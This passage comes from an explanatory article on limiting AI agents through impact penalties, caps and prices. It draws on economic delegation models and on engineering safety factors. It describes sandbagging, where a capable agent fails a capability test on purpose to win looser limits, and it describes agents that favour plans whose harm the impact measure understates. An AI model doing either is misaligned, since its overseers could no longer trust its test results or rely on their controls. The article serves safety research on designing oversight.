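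Testing what the agent can do is more promising, because a weak agent can't fake a pass. The danger is sandbagging, in which a capable agent fails on purpose. Leading AI companies already make deployment depend on capability tests, and Bergemann and colleagues treat these policies as a map from test scores to permissions. Whether testing helps depends on how an agent's bias is related to its capability.

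In one example, a weak agent can buy at most 0.7 units and a strong agent can buy any amount. If the weak agent has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the designers want to cap the weak agent at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.9. The strong agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would get it the tighter cap. The weak agent would like the looser cap but can't pass. Testing therefore works as well as knowing each agent's bias.

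Now suppose the weak agent has a bias of 0.1 and the strong one 0.5. The designers would like to leave the weak agent unrestricted and cap the strong one at 0.5. But the strong agent would then fail the test on purpose and buy up to 0.7. To remove this incentive, the designers must cap the weak agent at least as tightly as the strong one, and their best option is to give both the same cap. If the two types are equally common, that cap is 0.64, the same as without the test, so testing gains the designers nothing.

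Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, testing achieves as much as full knowledge would. If bias rises with capability, one common cap does as well as any policy based on tests. If the most capable agents are well aligned but those in the middle aren't, the best policy sets one cap for the middle range and a looser one for agents that prove they are above that range.

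The same incentive would arise when designers set the weight of an impact penalty. If stronger agents tend to be worse aligned, and designers plan to relax the penalty for agents that seem too weak to do damage, the strongest agents have a reason to seem weak.

### Trading the best case against the worst

The electricity cap works well because the designers know that the agent's errors are all on the high side. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the designers don't know whether their AI is fully aligned or set on doing as much harm as possible. The AI decides which patients get a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Each patient who benefits counts as +1, each patient harmed as −1, and each untreated patient as 0.

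The designers can fix the share of patients the AI treats and restrict the information it gets about each patient. For every design, Fudenberg and Liang calculate the payoff in the best case, where the AI is aligned and the information turns out to be as useful as it could be, and in the worst case, where the AI is misaligned and the information turns out to be as bad for the designers as it could be.

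In the main example, the treatment would help 4/9 of the patients. Treating everyone would do slightly more harm than good, so without the AI the designers treat nobody.

| Information the AI gets | Share treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 4/9 | +4/9 | −4/9 |
| Unrestricted | 1/6 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| Can't single out patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefit | 1/6 | +1/6 | −1/18 |

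With unrestricted information, an aligned AI treats only people who will benefit, and a misaligned AI treats only people who will be harmed. Lowering the share treated from 4/9 to 1/6 reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for any group of patients, and conclude that limiting the treatment rate reduces exposure to the AI but doesn't reduce the possible loss per unit of possible gain.

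Restricting the AI's information does improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. In the last row, the AI can still identify people who are certain to benefit, but not people who are certain to be harmed. Even the worst patients it can pick out have a 1/3 chance of benefit, so treating 1/6 of the population costs at most 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would use the AI with this restricted information, but not with unrestricted information.

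The best restriction always limits information about one outcome more than the other. If the treatment is unlikely to help a group, the AI should get information that identifies clear cases of benefit, but only limited information about who would be harmed. If the treatment will probably help, so that the default is to treat everyone, the AI should get information that identifies clear cases of harm, but only limited information about who would benefit.

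An impact penalty that only makes the agent do less of everything is like a limit on the number of treatments, because it reduces the benefit by as much as it reduces the risk. To do better, the penalty has to be higher for harmful plans than for helpful ones, as it was for the robot that could either break the vase or walk around it. But the one-for-one result applies only to an AI that is either perfect or malicious. An agent with a misspecified objective is usually somewhere in between, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work.

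### Which decisions to hand over

Designers can also restrict an agent by giving it only some decisions. Fudenberg and Liang find that designers should rely on the AI first for groups where the decision is nearly a toss-up, meaning that about half the patients would benefit from treatment. In one example, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. As the designers put more weight on the worst case, they stop using the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle group, and last the youngest.

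This is because the designers can guarantee that every patient the AI singles out has some minimum chance of benefit, but that minimum can't be higher than the average for the group. Among patients over 75, it can be at most 1/10, which is very little protection against an AI whose objective is to do harm.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when a misaligned agent is still worth using. Besides alignment, they consider the agent's accuracy and its reach, the range of options it has. They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead the principal to agree with its preferences. In practice, this requires nearly perfect alignment, though delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less.

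In one of their examples, Bob has better information than Alice, but not quite enough to make up for his different values. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own, she would always open it and gain 2 on average. Bob gets a hint that rules out one of the wrong values, but he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal chance. If Alice lets Bob decide, he sometimes opens a box he should leave shut and sometimes leaves a good one shut. She then gains about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

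In another example, Bob has exactly Alice's beliefs and values but can choose from five kinds of box, including two good ones that she can't get. If each kind is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 per decision on her own and 1.90 by delegating to Bob. She would still be better off delegating if Bob kept less than 1.23 for himself each time. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent's extra options can also make delegation much worse, because they may include worse ones.

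A limit on impact keeps some decisions away from the agent, so the designers no longer need the nearly perfect alignment that handing over everything would require. But it also reduces the agent's reach, which may have been the main reason for using a misaligned agent.

### A default and a hurdle

The figures for the electricity buyer are averages that assume the designers know how often each level of need occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The principal knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, and wants to minimize the expected loss in the worst-case state.

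By this standard, a fixed cap achieves nothing. With b = 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the agent still buys 0.3 too much whenever θ is 0.4 or less, and the loss in those states is 0.09, the same as with full discretion. He and colleagues prove that under any fixed delegation set, either the agent always takes the same action or, in some state, it does at least as much damage as its full bias allows. The designers' best choice is therefore full discretion if b is below 0.5 and a fixed purchase of 0.5 if it is above.

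To do better, the principal has to make the set partly random. The best rule has three parts:

- a default action, which is always available;
- a gap above the default, which is never available;
- a range of larger actions above the gap, which is available only some of the time, with its lower and upper ends drawn at random.

With b = 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the gap runs from there to about 0.59. When θ = 0, the agent would like to buy 0.5, which falls in the gap. It stays with the default because 0.59 is no closer to what it wants than 0.41 is. It buys more than the default only if θ is high enough to make the larger purchase attractive, so that choice shows the need is real. This rule lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. With b = 0.3, the improvement is much smaller, from 0.090 to 0.081.

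He and his colleagues see a similar pattern in how companies approve investments. A manager can keep up routine spending without asking, but a major expansion has to pass a review, after which the manager has a much larger budget. An AI agent could follow a similar rule, taking a few routine actions freely but having to pass a demanding check before doing anything bigger. Random limits would be harder to justify to the people who depend on the agent, although the principal can make the random draw at the approval stage, after the agent has asked for more discretion.

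The result that matters most for misspecification is that when the principal knows only that the agent's bias is between 0 and b, the best rule is still the one designed for a bias of b. Under any delegation set, a less biased agent never leaves the principal worse off than a more biased one would. Designers can therefore plan for the worst bias they consider possible without estimating the actual one.

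### A cap or a price

An impact penalty is a price rather than a limit. Bergemann and colleagues compare caps and prices in the same quadratic model. If the agent pays λ for every unit it buys, it maximizes

−(a − θ − b)² − λ × a

which is highest at a = θ + b − λ/2. With λ = 2b, the agent buys exactly θ, and the designers lose nothing. A price can thus correct a known bias completely, whereas the best cap for b = 0.3 still leaves an expected loss of 0.054. The cap binds only on days of high need, but the price corrects the agent every day.

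If the designers guess the bias wrong, the bias that remains under the price is the actual bias minus their guess. The next table shows the expected loss when they prepare for a bias of 0.3 with either a cap of 0.7 or a price of 0.6.

| Actual bias | Full discretion | Cap of 0.7 | Price of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.04 |
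| 1 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.123 | 2.89 |

The price does better when the actual bias is between 0.15 and about 0.65. Outside that range the cap does better, and for large biases it does much better. Under the cap, an agent with a bias above 0.7 buys 0.7 every day, so a still larger bias makes no difference, whereas under the price the loss keeps growing. The bound LB/λ on the harm from a penalized agent doesn't rule out this growth, because the agent's possible gain B also grows with its bias.

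The better choice between a penalty and a cap depends on what kind of uncertainty the designers have about the agent's bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, a penalty of 0.6 per unit of impact leaves an expected loss of 0.04, compared with 0.057 for the best cap. If the agent instead has a 90% chance of being perfectly aligned and otherwise has a bias of 1, the best penalty leaves an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.019 for the best cap, which is about 0.76. Raising the rare bias from 1 to 5 increases the loss under the best penalty to 2.25 but doesn't change the loss under the cap. A penalty therefore suits an error that the designers can roughly estimate, while a cap suits a small chance of a very large error, which is closer to what people fear from a misspecified objective.

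Planning for the worst also leads to a much smaller loss with a cap than with a price. If the designers prepare for a bias of 0.5 and the actual bias is 0.1, a cap of 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.046. A price of 1, which would be right for a bias of 0.5, makes the agent buy 0.4 too little every day. The loss is then 0.16, about twice the loss without the agent.

The effect of a price also depends on how much weight the agent puts on its objective. If its proxy reward were three times as large, a price of 0.6 would lower its purchases by only 0.1 and leave it buying 0.2 too much. A cap of 0.7 would have the same effect as before. Donald Hobson preferred a hard constraint on impact for a similar reason.

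Prices can work better than limits if designers measure impact from a sensible baseline. Suppose the agent might aim 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal chance. A price on each unit bought is useless, since it corrects one error and worsens the other. A delegation set that limits purchases to between 0.3 and 0.7 reduces the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.054. But if the agent pays 0.6 for each unit of departure from 0.5, the amount the factory would buy without it, the loss falls to 0.042. This is an impact penalty in the usual sense, and designers can use it without knowing the direction of the error. It still fails if the bias is very large.

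Designers can combine a price with a cap. If the agent's bias is either 0.1 or 0.5, adding a cap of 0.8 to the price of 0.6 lowers the expected loss from 0.04 to about 0.035. The price corrects the typical error, and the cap limits the damage if the agent is much more biased than expected.

Someone also has to set the cap or the price, and this could be another model, like the overseers in Overman and Bayati's scheme. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor in this role that can see the agent's bias but is biased itself. If the monitor may choose any price, it can make the agent act exactly as the monitor prefers, so the monitor's bias replaces the agent's.

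Designers should give a flawed monitor a more powerful tool only if the agent is likely enough to be more biased than the monitor. Suppose the monitor aims 0.1 too high, and the agent has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. If the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, the designers do best to let the monitor only approve or reject the agent as a whole. Between 9% and 12%, they should let it set limits, and above 12% they should let it set prices.

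In theory, the designers can avoid this problem with a fixed menu of price schedules. Bergemann and colleagues construct one in which the monitor does best by reporting the agent's bias truthfully, as long as the designers know an upper limit on the monitor's own bias. If the monitor misreports, the menu makes some extreme actions tempting to the agent, which hurts the monitor more than the lie helps it. But the designers must know precisely how the agent responds to rewards, and few would want to rely on that knowledge when a mistake leads straight to an extreme action.

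### Where the analogy breaks

Economists usually take the agent's goals as given and look for incentives that will make it act well. Designers of AI systems can also change the goals. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is smaller than it looks, because programmers have to work around the limits of their tools much as employers work around their employees' dislike of hard work. An impact penalty combines the two approaches. It discourages impact as an incentive would, but the designers build it into the objective, so, as Hubinger pointed out, it may not restrain the agent that training produces. A spending limit enforced by a bank avoids this problem because it works whatever the agent's goals are.

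The delegation models also assume that the principal can observe the agent's action and enforce the set of permitted actions, so an agent with a cap of 0.7 cannot choose 0.8. Some permissions for AI agents can be enforced this way, such as a limit on payments or a list of files the agent may change. But designers cannot directly block much of what an impact penalty is supposed to discourage, and they observe it only through an imperfect measure.

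Economists have found less encouraging results for weaker forms of control. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe models in which the principal must pay to inspect what the agent proposes, and the agent may misreport when an inspection is unlikely. In another model, the principal never inspects proposals and only rules options in or out beforehand. No such rule can guarantee any fixed share of what the principal could get by seeing every option, and finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

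In these models, the agent also makes only one choice, so the designers can't learn from its behavior and tighten the cap. Bergemann and colleagues note that their theory can treat a long series of actions as a single choice, but they expect the best rules to be hard to calculate when there are so many possible choices.

Treating a series of actions as one choice also exposes the quadratic model's most important assumption, that an action is a single number. Numbers have an obvious order (0.9 is more than 0.7), and the agent's bias lies along the same line as the cap. An AI agent's possible plans have no such natural order. A plan to reorganize a company's files is neither more nor less than a plan to email its customers. Designers need an impact measure to rank these plans by size before they can cap or penalize them. The economic results show what designers can gain once they have a good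 measure, but they don't provide one or cover an agent that can act outside what the designers measure.

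## What do engineers' safety factors show about designing for unknown errors?

Engineers' safety factors show that a crude margin can protect people against errors nobody has identified, as long as those errors all use up the same margin. A beam with extra strength can hold despite heavy snow, poor steel or an arithmetic mistake, but the extra strength helps much less against failures that don't depend on strength. An impact penalty is also a margin against unidentified errors, but it meets only some of the conditions that make safety factors dependable.

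### What a safety factor is

A safety factor is a structure's capacity divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. If a beam can carry 150 tonnes and they expect 100, the factor is 1.5. The safety margin is the capacity minus the expected load, here 50 tonnes. *Safe Design*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example of a margin. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines the factor more cautiously, using the largest burden "not believed to cause damage" as the capacity, since the capacity is itself an estimate.

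The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Factor of safety* (2010), requires a factor of 1.5 for large airplanes on the limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service. The wording dates from 1970 and was still current in February 2026. The Code sets the same factor for large helicopters. For smaller airplanes, its *Special factors of safety* requires an additional factor for any part that has uncertain strength, that is likely to deteriorate in service, or that varies because of uncertainties in manufacturing or inspection.

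Lift ropes need much higher factors. In *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes*, the California Department of Industrial Relations calculates the factor by multiplying the breaking strength of one rope by the number of ropes under load, then dividing by the largest static load on them. Six ropes that each break at 10,000 pounds have a factor of 10 under a 6,000-pound load. The required factor rises with the speed of the rope. US rules for hoists on construction sites require a factor of 7.60 at 50 feet per minute and 10.25 at 500.

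A factor of 10 doesn't make a lift rope nearly seven times as safe as a wing, because the two factors apply to different loads. The limit load on a wing already includes the worst gusts and maneuvers that engineers expect, while the load on the rope is only the load at rest. The European lift standard, which Shen, Shen and colleagues quote in *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, also uses the force in the rope when the car is stationary. The rope's factor therefore has to cover starting, stopping, bending over pulleys and wear, as well as anything unexpected.

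Toxicologists divide by a safety factor instead of multiplying. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 that the acceptable daily intake of a food additive should be a hundredth of a dose found in animal experiments. Regulators still widely use this factor of 100, and now often explain it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people multiplied by another 10 for differences among people.

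### Which errors a factor absorbs

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors should compensate for:

- loads higher than the engineers foresaw;
- materials worse than they foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

All five draw on the same reserve. Suppose a beam has a safety factor of 1.5, with a capacity of 150 and an expected load of 100. If the load turns out to be 20% higher and the steel 15% weaker, the beam has to carry 120 and can carry 127.5, so it holds. The engineers didn't need to predict which errors would occur. But little of the reserve is left, and the beam would fail if its true capacity were another 10% lower because their theory had overstated its strength.

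Hansson classes the first two sources as variability and the other three as genuine uncertainty. Engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary and describe the variation with probabilities, but these probabilities become unreliable for extreme values. Suppose a load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Lognormal and gamma distributions fitted to these values look almost the same near the middle, and both give about a 24% chance that the load exceeds 110. But the chance that it exceeds 200 is about one in 850,000 under the lognormal distribution and one in 15 million under the gamma. Engineers rarely have enough data to tell which distribution is right, and Hansson considers this a major reason why they often use safety factors even against variability.

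The three kinds of uncertainty are harder to express as probabilities because they concern mistakes in the engineers' theory and calculations. Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could include a correction for its own possible errors. Designers of AI systems are in much the same position with a proxy objective, because if they knew how it differed from the true objective, they would fix it.

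Engineers usually choose a safety factor to guard against one failure mechanism, such as permanent bending or metal fatigue, and may use different factors for different mechanisms. A mechanism that nobody knows about can't have its own factor. Extra strength protects against an unknown mechanism only if that mechanism adds load or weakens the material. For example, a beam with a factor of 1.5 can lose up to a third of its strength to unforeseen corrosion and still carry the expected load.

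The blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) mentions the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State as a famous case of a previously unknown failure mode. The bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, although its designers had allowed for much stronger steady winds. The wind set the deck twisting, and the twisting grew until the bridge broke up. A larger reserve of strength against steady wind would not have removed the cause, which lay in the deck's shape and flexibility.

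Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had discussed their similar problems with safety factors. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) explain in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that toxicologists apply a separate factor for each gap in their knowledge. If 50 milligrams per kilogram has no harmful effect in animals, the two usual factors of 10 reduce the reference dose for people to 0.5. If the animal studies were also too short, a further factor of 5 reduces it to 0.1.

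Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists can't always lower these factors as they learn more, because new evidence might show that people are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are.

### Why a factor is not a probability

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing. Suppose a structure has a mean load of 100 and a mean strength of 150, each with a standard deviation of 15. If load and strength vary independently and follow normal distributions, strength minus load has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21.2. The structure fails if this difference is below zero, which is 50/21.2 = 2.36 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure is about 0.9%. If both standard deviations are 30 instead, the probability is about 12%.

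| Standard deviation of load and of strength | Chance of failure with a factor of 1.5 | Factor needed for a 0.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.33 |
| 15 | 0.9% | 1.50 |
| 30 | 12% | 2.00 |

A factor of 1.5 is therefore more than enough for a well-understood structure but dangerously low for a poorly understood one. In this example, doubling both standard deviations while keeping the same factor makes failure about 13 times as likely.

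Modern building codes deal with part of this problem with partial safety factors. Engineers start from a high value of the load, which the actual load exceeds only 5% of the time, and a low value of the strength, which the actual strength falls below only 5% of the time. They multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by another. The structure passes if the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

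With standard deviations of 15, the high load and the low strength are both about 125, so the structure would pass only if both partial factors were about 1. With standard deviations of 30, the high load is about 149 and the low strength about 101, so the structure fails even without partial factors. The method thus accounts for variation in load and strength, but engineers still have to know how large that variation is.

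### Should engineers use probabilities instead?

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failure, so engineers might do better to calculate the chance directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and strength both vary, the ratio between them is a statistical distribution, and no single value of it has any engineering significance. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) describes how odd current practice can look when engineers calculate stresses to within 0.01% and then add 50% to 100% for safety.

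Engineers can also use probabilities to compare the cost of more steel with the risk it removes. The Technical University of Munich project *Structural design code of the 21th century* is looking for a better balance between material and safety. Most building codes use simple structural models that often err on the safe side, so a building may be stronger than its official factors suggest. The researchers call this extra strength "hidden safety" and want to make it visible.

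The main objection is that a calculated probability leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose engineers put the chance of a collapse at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, which would make the chance of collapse one in ten. The overall chance is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times what they calculated.

Nobody has good data on how often a new type of calculation is seriously wrong. If engineers included the chance of such a mistake, as supporters of probabilistic design might suggest, their answer would depend mainly on a guess. Hansson imagines a ship calculated to be so safe that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save, and thinks a good engineer would still include them.

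In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, while safety factors can also cover errors that have no meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder, who supports the probabilistic approach, observes in *Reliability based structural design* that it should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

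Clausen and Cantwell defend safety factors as practical rules for people who lack the data or time to find the best decision, not as definitions of what the best decision is. They compare safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little time for people with slow reactions, and four would add safety that most drivers don't need. The rule therefore reflects knowledge about probabilities and about what people value, even though nobody calculated it from either.

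Other engineers think this debate overlooks the main cause of failure. Brehm and Hertle (2021), in *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, report that the great majority of structural failures involve human error, which they say safety factors do not cover. Thorburn and MacArthur warn that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real danger, gross error in design or construction.

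The size of the error explains the apparent conflict with Hansson's list, which includes human error. A safety factor of 1.5 will absorb a mistake that overstates a beam's strength by 10%, but not one that leaves out the beam. A misspecified objective is also a design error and may be small or large, so an impact penalty is no substitute for checking the objective.

### "A safety factor of three"

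The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials had persuaded themselves that the joint was safe.

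Gas had damaged the O-rings on earlier flights, and on one flight it had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring didn't fail until they cut it one full radius deep. Officials therefore said that there was "a safety factor of three".

Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load its designers expected. The bridge hasn't collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either. Any erosion meant that the joint wasn't working as designed and that its designers didn't fully understand why, so they had no reason to think the next flight would do no more damage than the last.

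Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had fitted it to data instead of deriving it fully from physics. Some measurements were twice what the model predicted. So if the predicted erosion was a third of the radius, two-thirds was quite possible, which would have reduced the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5. Gas had also blown past some of the rings, which showed that a ring could fail with little or no erosion, so the depth of the erosion was not a complete measure of the danger.

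Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts, including the turbine blades of a fuel pump. When cracks appeared in some blades, NASA set a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the shortest running time after which anyone had found a crack.

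Officials defended this limit as conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. Feynman pointed out that two other turbines with at least that much running time had 17 cracked blades between them. Some later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Officials eventually argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that standard no engine had failed.

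In both cases, officials treated a run of successes as evidence that they could accept a smaller reserve. *Factors of safety* describes the same temptation in ordinary engineering, where people may decide that past designs were too conservative because they worked, and then reduce the factor.

### Safety margins for AI

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups: removing hazards from the design, keeping safety reserves, making sure a system fails safely, and adding procedures such as audits and training. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for a counterpart to each group in machine learning.

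Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give formulas for the safety reserves. Write R(h, θ) for the expected loss of a model h under conditions θ (theta), which the designers don't know, and R*(θ) for the lowest expected loss possible if they did know them. The designers choose the model with the smallest value of one of these:

factor: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

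margin: the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

Suppose the best possible error rate is 1% in ordinary conditions and 10% in unusual ones. Model A has error rates of 2% and 12%, and model B has 1.5% and 15%. B is better by the first formula, because its error rate is never more than 1.5 times the best possible rate, while A's can be twice that rate. A is better by the second formula, because its error rate is never more than 2 percentage points above the best possible rate, while B's can be 5 points above it.

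This is a form of worst-case planning that covers only the conditions the designers have included in θ. It can account for mismatches between the training data and the real world that the designers can describe, but not for unknown failure mechanisms, the fourth item on Hansson's list.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the idea less formally. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security generally define measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and use them to decide whether the model is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin when they do this. The margin has to allow for three things:

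- The model may become more capable after the company has assessed it.
- The assessment may have missed some of what the model could already do.
- Someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards.

The code sets no numerical margin. Each company has to choose one that suits the risk and describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. This opens the company's reasoning to challenge, but a margin without a number is harder to check than a factor of 1.5 on a wing.

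### An impact penalty as a safety factor

An impact penalty can have something like a safety factor. Turner's condition for a hard limit on impact has a ratio of 1 + α between the impact of the lowest-impact catastrophe and that of the lowest-impact reasonable plan, and this ratio works like a safety factor. With α = 0.5, it would be 1.5, the safety factor used for airplanes.

With a penalty instead of a hard limit, the capacity is the measured impact at which serious harm begins, and the load is the largest impact the agent will accept, which is at most B/λ. With B = 10 and λ = 5, as before, B/λ is 2 units. If serious harm begins at 6 units, the safety factor is 3, and doubling λ doubles it to 6.

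Raising the weight λ also protects against errors in the impact measure, whatever their cause. In the example of the four goods, with a weight of 1, people were no worse off as long as the measure recorded at least 64% of each loss. With a weight of 2, it would need to record only 32%, because the agent responds to the weight multiplied by the recorded loss. But no weight helps with a loss that the measure doesn't record at all, just as safety factors didn't help with the twisting of the deck at Tacoma Narrows.

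Engineers can rely on safety factors partly because they know what the units mean. The load on a rope and its breaking strength are both forces, so their ratio means the same thing for every rope. The units of an impact penalty depend on design choices, such as which auxiliary goals to include. AUP's SCALE term removes the arbitrary units of reward, but it doesn't show how much harm a given penalty represents. In the example above, 6 units was an assumed threshold for serious harm, and designers have no established way to measure the real one.

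Toxicologists don't know the exact relationship between dose and harm in people either, but they still use their factor of 100. Clausen and Cantwell note that using it depends on a smaller dose never being more dangerous than a larger one. A safety factor on impact needs a similar assumption, that less impact never leads to more harm. In the failing power grid, that assumption was false under an inaction baseline, because the agent with the least impact let the whole region lose power.

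Engineers also test things until they break. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on proof of structure, which the FAA discusses in *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, calls for strength tests on large airplanes unless there is good reason to trust the analysis alone. Designers can test an impact penalty in a similar way, by lowering λ in a simulation until the agent causes harm. In the room with the vase, the robot breaks it if λ is below about 0.32, so the default of 0.67 has a safety factor of about 2 against that failure.

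This factor applies to one vase in one room. A rope maker can break a sample and expect the rest of the batch to behave much the same, but another room may have a longer detour or a more rewarding shortcut. The designers of an agent that runs a real power grid can't cause blackouts to find the limit, so they have to rely on a simulation, which may omit the same things as the objective.

Tests like these also need the right definition of failure. In the vase example, the robot broke the vase at a penalty of about 0.69. Someone who treated the bound of 1.34 as the limit of safe operation could still claim a safety factor of almost two. The designers should have expected the robot to take the detour, at a penalty of about 0.16. As with the O-rings, the unexpected result is a reason to stop and look for the fault, even though it is well within the limit.

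The largest difference between structural safety factors and impact penalties is that most loads on a structure, such as wind on a bridge, do not adapt to its weaknesses. People can be an exception, and Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. An AI agent with an impact penalty, however, favors plans whose impact the measure understates, even if it isn't trying to evade the penalty.

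Suppose a plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of doing more than three times as much harm as the measure indicates, which would defeat a safety factor of three. If an agent compares 1,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one would defeat the safety factor is 63%, and with 5,000 plans it is over 99%. The agent won't necessarily choose such a plan, but the understated penalty makes it more likely to. The comparison with engineering therefore works best for an agent that considers few plans, in conditions close to those its designers tested it in.

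## How strong should the penalty be, and what does it cost?

The penalty should be strong enough that a careful plan scores higher than a harmful one, but weak enough that the careful plan still scores higher than doing nothing. Designers can't calculate the right strength without knowing what is wrong with the objective, so they have to find it by trial or adjust it after each failure. In tests, workable penalties have sometimes left the agent's reward unchanged and sometimes reduced it by a quarter or more.

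### The range of weights that work

Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan, or follow a harmful plan that earns more proxy reward. Write r for the reward that the careful plan gains over doing nothing and i for its measured impact, and write R and I for the same quantities under the harmful plan. If the harmful plan has the larger impact, the agent chooses the careful plan when

(R − r) / (I − i) < λ < r / i

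If the penalty is below this range, the agent does harm, and if it is above, the agent stays idle. The range exists only if r/i is larger than R/I, meaning that the careful plan earns more reward per unit of measured impact than the harmful one.

In the room with the vase, the detour earns 0.729 for an impact of 0.16, or about 4.6 per unit. The direct route earns 0.9 for an impact of 0.69, or about 1.3 per unit. Any λ between about 0.32 and 4.6 makes the agent take the detour, so designers have a wide range to choose from. In the failing power grid, opening the connection earned more per unit of impact than lowering the voltage, so no value of λ made the agent lower the voltage, which was the safer plan.

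Designers can widen the range by capping the task reward. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted this reward to have an upper bound that the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty. If the robot's reward for crossing the room were capped at 0.75, the direct route would yield only 0.021 more reward than the detour, and the lower end of the range would fall from 0.32 to 0.04.

Designers who don't know which plans are harmful can't work out the range of suitable weights. Naiff and Goel add that this range may be unstable, and that designers may wrongly believe their weight is still within it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. Naiff and Goel consider choosing the weight an open problem even for a penalty that measures impact correctly.

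The value of λ also means little by itself. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the main reward by 10, they must also multiply λ by 10 to keep the same behavior. AUP experiments have used weights of 0.67, 0.1 and 0.01, but these numbers don't show which agent was the most cautious, because the experiments didn't all scale the penalty the same way.

AUP's SCALE term provides one fixed reference point for choosing λ. In most of the AUP gridworlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterward. All the auxiliary values drop to zero, and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. Reaching the goal is then worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never does it.

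Researchers have interpreted λ in several ways besides the odds of correction. Turner's group loosely describes it as the designers' belief about how badly they may have misspecified the reward. Lindner and colleagues also treat it as the value that makes a penalized agent behave as if it had a fixed limit on impact. Designers can't use either interpretation to set λ without first knowing the size of their mistake or the right limit.

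### Starting high and lowering the weight

The usual proposal is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. If the steps are small enough and a safe range exists, the first useful thing the agent does will be the careful plan.

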